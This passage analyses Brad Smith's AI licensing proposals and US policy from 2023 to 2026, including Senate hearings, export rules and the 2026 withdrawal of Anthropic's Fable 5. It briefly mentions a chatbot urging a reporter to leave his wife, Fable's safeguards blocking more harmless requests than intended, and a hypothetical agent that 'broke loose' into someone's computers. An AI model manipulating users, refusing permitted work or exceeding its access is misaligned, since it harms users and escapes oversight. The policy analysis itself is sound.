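His criticism applies directly to the framework's licence conditions, since a company could run all four required programmes and still sell a harmful product. The senators had partly answered it with private lawsuits and a few outright bans. Smith's plan was more open to the criticism, because he had taken no position on those lawsuits and his licence had no pass mark. Without one, a company could not fail the safety tests, which would make them box-checking.

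The difference is clearest for facial recognition, which the senators would have licensed, while Hartzog wanted to ban biometric surveillance in public spaces altogether. He thought that lawmakers who went straight to guardrails never asked whether a system should exist, and a licence for such surveillance could make it look acceptable. But his evidence came mostly from privacy and surveillance, so it supports bans on particular uses better than any rule for a general model, which people can use for good or bad purposes.

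### Hawley's challenge on child safety

Hawley asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing Chat from 13 and add age checks that parents could rely on. He reminded Smith that the chatbot had urged a *New York Times* reporter to leave his wife. Smith replied that the reporter had spent two hours trying to break a system that only about 20,000 people could then use, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. He defended access for teenagers by describing a South Korean plan for AI tutors in mathematics, coding and English. Hawley said he did not want children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig".

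Smith said the licensing obligation was there because he was not asking for trust. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Smith explained that he meant the one in the senators' framework. Hawley wanted a commitment from Microsoft that day, but Smith would not give it.

Hawley had found a weakness in Smith's answer. Microsoft was offering the product while the safeguard Smith cited was only an outline, and the company could have raised the age limit without waiting for Congress. Even licensing GPT-4 would not necessarily have helped, because the age limit was part of the application, and Smith relied mainly on existing law to govern applications. The law he cited, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, restricts how companies handle the data of children under 13, so it does not regulate what a chatbot tells a 14-year-old.

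Hawley followed up with seven written questions, none of them about licensing. In its answers, Microsoft (2023) kept the age limit at 13. It said an age gate stopped younger children from opening an account without a parent's verified consent, and that child accounts could not use the full chatbot. It called this the industry's best practice, but did not describe any check on users who lied about their age. It was testing a stronger method on adult Xbox players, matching a selfie to an identity document, but warned that such checks raised privacy problems.

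In its written answers, Microsoft also qualified Smith's sworn testimony about who could see Bing Chat conversations. Hawley had asked whether a Microsoft engineer in China could see what an American child typed into Bing Chat, and Smith had said he didn't believe so but would check. Microsoft wrote that engineers outside the United States had no standing access to chats linked to a user's name, but could obtain chats without the account details when their work required it.

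Senator John Kennedy doubted that Congress was ready to write a comprehensive AI law and expected it to take "baby steps". Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, while Smith told GeekWire that some legislation might start to move in 2024 and that the executive branch would act sooner. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill to bar the deployment of advanced models until they met safety criteria (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

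## What US policy adopted from 2023 to 2026, and what Smith asked for later

Smith predicted in 2023 that the executive branch would act on AI before Congress, and it did. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which adopted the parts of Smith's plan that gave the government information. Developers had to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. But the order created no licensing agency, and it did not let officials block a model's release because of poor test results. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

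The AI Diffusion Rule, a trade rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, came closer to Smith's proposed licence for data centres. It capped the number of advanced chips that companies could ship to a second tier of countries, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel, and set security standards for the data centres holding them. Smith wanted to drop the caps and keep the standards. He told senators that year that American companies should be able to export even their best chips to a data centre if a trusted provider ran it, kept the Chinese military out and guarded against uses such as designing a biological weapon, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

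Those conditions resemble the ones he proposed for licensed data centres in 2023, but this time he proposed them for exports rather than for every US facility that ran a frontier model. The Trump administration was already rescinding the rule when he testified.

### Smith's testimony in May 2025

Smith testified on 8 May 2025 at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on how the United States could stay ahead of China. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, strongly opposed European-style regulation. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) asked for faster permits for data centres and power lines, more money for basic research, and training for half a million new electricians over ten years. The written testimony did not mention a licence for models or a new regulator.

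In 2025 Smith again divided AI into applications, models and data centres, this time to explain investment rather than to assign legal duties, as he had in 2023: data centres make better models possible, better models attract people who build applications, and customers' spending on applications pays for more data centres. He mentioned government approval mainly as a source of delay, telling the committee that a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine. The data-centre licence he had proposed, though meant for safety rather than construction, would have been another approval to wait for.

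Smith's answer to Cruz is better evidence of his position than the omission of licensing from his testimony, which shows little because the testimony was on another subject. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the country to create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI, as he believed the European Union had done. Altman said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and added that "we have to be very careful not to have these preapproval requirements", including in the states, because they would really slow innovation.

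A licence to deploy a model is a preapproval requirement, and in September 2023 Smith had told the Senate that some cases needed one. He may have been rejecting only the heavy-handed version that Cruz described, and may still have been willing to accept a narrow licence for a few frontier models. But he did not make that exception, and a senator listening would reasonably have concluded that he opposed a narrow licence too.

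At the end of the hearing, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws, or another way for federal law to override them. Smith said it would help the industry if the federal government could lead, "especially in the areas around product safety and pre-release reviews". He had also warned against preapproval that day. The two positions are compatible if a review ends with a report and leaves the company free to release the model, but Smith did not say whether he meant that.

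Microsoft and OpenAI already had their own approval process. Senator John Hickenlooper asked how Microsoft tested Copilot, its AI assistant, and which independent teams took part. Smith described a joint Deployment Safety Board, where the two companies "decide together whether something is safe to deploy", and a second board inside Microsoft for the finished application. He named no outside reviewer. The companies deciding whether to release a model would also profit from it, so the process relied on the kind of self-restraint that Smith had argued in 2023 society should not have to depend on.

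Smith's written answers after the hearing help explain why the licence he proposed in 2023 had no pass mark. Senator Maria Cantwell asked what standards NIST should develop. Smith replied that there was "a dearth of consensus reference points", even within the industry, on which AI risks were most likely and how to test for them reliably. He wanted NIST to work out how to tell whether a safety test was scientifically valid. He also supported the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. If there was still no agreement in 2025 on what to measure, an agency issuing licences in 2023 would have had to settle much of the science itself.

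Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, wrote that all four executives at the hearing had urged a hands-off approach. The description fits Altman better than Smith. Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023, when he had proposed a federal licensing agency, and Altman told the senators that he had become more afraid of policy going too far. Smith told Senator Todd Young that the United States could not influence other countries' rules if it did nothing. He cited privacy, where Europe had legislated and the United States had not, and said most sizeable American companies now followed European law at home. He advised starting with the "lightweight approach" that Cruz favoured and building international support for it.

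### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and the delay of GPT-5.6

In June 2026, the government decided that Anthropic's newest models were a cybersecurity risk. At the time, it had no power like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026), Smith says that officials first asked Anthropic to take its Fable 5 model off the market, and that the company refused. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Tech Jack Solutions reported that the order covered foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer worldwide, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to find out which users were foreign.

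On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to demand the legal and technical basis for the directive.

Within weeks of the order to Anthropic, officials pressed OpenAI to hold back the public release of its GPT-5.6 models and to limit early access to partners the government had vetted. OpenAI complied, and Nolan mentions no formal order against the company.

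Both restrictions eased in July. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on 1 July, and OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Anthropic had added safeguards to Fable that flagged more requests, and it acknowledged that its restrictions were catching more harmless ones than it intended. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complained to his engineers in mid-July that Fable was "so editorially controlled", as Quartz (2026) reported from remarks that CNBC had obtained. Any licensing agency would face the same difficulty, because a condition that makes a model safer can also make it less useful to people who mean no harm.

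### Why critics called it licensing

An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It explicitly avoided a formal licensing system, which would have required developers to get the government's approval. On paper, a developer could therefore release a model without the review.

Anthropic's experience made that choice look much less voluntary. A developer that has seen officials shut down a competitor's model has good reason to get their agreement first, even if no law requires it. Critics told Nolan that the result looked something like a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules. The government had not disclosed which models it would vet or how a company became a "trusted partner", and it had put Anthropic and OpenAI through different processes with no published standard for either.

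The resemblance to Smith's plan lies mostly in the power to keep a model off the market.

| Part of the proposal | Smith's plan, 2023 | Government action on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Compute at first, then capability | No published criterion |
| Notice of training | Developer notifies the agency before a large run | Officials acted on finished models |
| Testing before release | Mandatory | Voluntary review under the June order |
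| Power to refuse release | Agency refuses or withdraws a licence | Export controls for Anthropic, pressure on OpenAI |
| New agency | Yes | No; the Commerce Department issued the order to Anthropic |
| Duties on data centres | Operators need a licence | Officials dealt with the developers |

Smith also wanted the government to examine a model before anyone relied on it, but Fable 5 was already on the market when the Commerce Department acted. One British lawmaker said hospitals and researchers had lost access to crucial technology overnight. Blocking the model before release would have disappointed customers without interrupting their work.

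The legal basis was weaker as well. Legal experts noted that export controls were not designed for widely available models used over the internet, and they doubted that the order to Anthropic would have survived a court challenge. A licensing statute would at least give a judge something to check the agency's decision against. But Smith's blueprint left out a pass mark and a right of appeal. If Congress had enacted it without adding them, developers could have made much the same complaint about the new agency.

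One practical assumption behind Smith's plan is that a government can have a closed model withdrawn after release. The episode did support this assumption, because Anthropic was able to switch Fable 5 off everywhere.

### Smith's view in July 2026

Smith told Nolan on the sidelines of a United Nations-backed AI summit in early July that the government had been right to act on Fable, because it had information about an urgent cybersecurity risk. He also said that frontier models needed an assessment before release. But officials had found that export control was their only regulatory tool, and he thought it was not enough for the job.

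Smith said that "everyone is reluctant to say there should be regulation", but that the country already had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", and businesses could not plan on that basis. He wanted the government to avoid being heavy-handed but to have "enough of a touch that you can do what needs to be done".

This was closer to his 2023 position than his warning about preapproval had been. He was now defending a government decision to take a commercial model off the market and asking for better legal powers to make such decisions. However, in the remarks that Nolan quotes, Smith does not specify those powers, which could include a licence or be limited to mandatory testing and an emergency power to suspend a model.

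Microsoft had its own reasons for wanting clearer rules. It was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and the order to Anthropic had alarmed the governments of some of its foreign customers. A French politician compared the shutdown to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called it a lesson in relying too much on a few providers. Smith answered that the order was an attempt to take the model away from everyone, and that they had misread it as an attempt to cut off foreigners. But he accepted that the US government and American companies now had to prove that supply would be reliable, since "people will not buy what we have to sell" without that confidence.

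Published rules would help with this, because a hospital in France could then find out in advance why the United States might withdraw a model. But they would not remove the risk. The agency Smith proposed in 2023 could also have withdrawn a licence, and foreign customers would then have lost the model.

### Brakes, incident reports and sign-off

The informal interventions continued in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, according to *Milk is more regulated than AI, Microsoft’s Brad Smith tells the BBC* (Constantin, 2026). Companies also made voluntary pledges under a White House accord. In a BBC podcast released on 11 October, Smith called such pledges a good step but said they were no longer enough.

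After the 2025 hearing, Smith argued that AI was moving "faster than the speed of safety" and called for global rules. "Right now, your washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI," he told the BBC, adding that every carton of milk in a grocery store had to be inspected. He had been using the milk comparison since at least February 2024, when he asked in Euronews' *Microsoft President on how AI is going to change life* (2024) whether the world's most powerful technology shouldn't have at least as much regulation.

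One of the three measures Smith discussed with the BBC was the emergency brake from the 2023 blueprint. He now wanted it to cover AI that controlled autonomous devices as well as AI that controlled critical infrastructure. The brake would be both at the company running the model and in the cloud infrastructure the model runs on.

The duty to report incidents now emphasized telling victims. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions on its own) "broke loose" and got into someone's computers, the law would require that the victim be told, as already happens after a data breach. In 2023 Smith had mostly discussed developers reporting to a regulator, which helps officials notice patterns. Telling the victim would not prevent the first break-in, but it has a more immediate benefit because a company could then fix the security hole and check what the agent took. This requirement is also the easiest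 of the three to legislate because it would work without a licence or a new agency.

Smith considered the last measure the biggest and most important. Under it, government evaluators would sign off on frontier models before release. He compared this to the inspection of milk and the certification of passenger aircraft. He had used the aircraft comparison in 2023 to explain his proposed licence to the Senate.

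### Whether Smith still wants a licence

If the law barred companies from releasing a frontier model without the evaluators' signature, that signature would be a licence to deploy, whatever Congress called it. Constantin's article is slightly inconsistent about how firmly Smith asked for this. The summary under its headline lists government sign-off among the things he wants, but the text describes this as a question of "whether" evaluators should sign off models. Smith's quoted words are cautious. He said that people already knew how to do this for other products and should "think about how to apply it to AI".

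Smith had most likely returned to the idea of mandatory approval but was avoiding the word "licence". He had said that voluntary pledges were not enough, and aircraft certification is mandatory. He may instead have meant a weaker requirement, under which evaluators would have to examine each model but could not stop its release. That would match the pre-release review he supported in May 2025 and fit his warning against preapproval. In his quoted remarks from 2026, he neither repeats nor withdraws that warning.

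There is less evidence that he still wants a new American agency. In his reported remarks from July and October 2026, he neither asked for one nor rejected the idea. He told the BBC that the United Kingdom was best placed to lead on global rules because its AI Security Institute had the world's strongest technical ability to test models, and because people in Washington saw London differently from Brussels.

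That was a shrewd political judgement after a hearing at which Cruz had blamed European rules for killing the continent's technology industry. It also addressed the shortage of reliable tests that Smith had described to Cantwell. But although a British institute could test a model, it had no legal power to keep it off the American market. An American body would still have to make that decision, either a new agency or an existing one, such as the Commerce Department, under a clearer statute.
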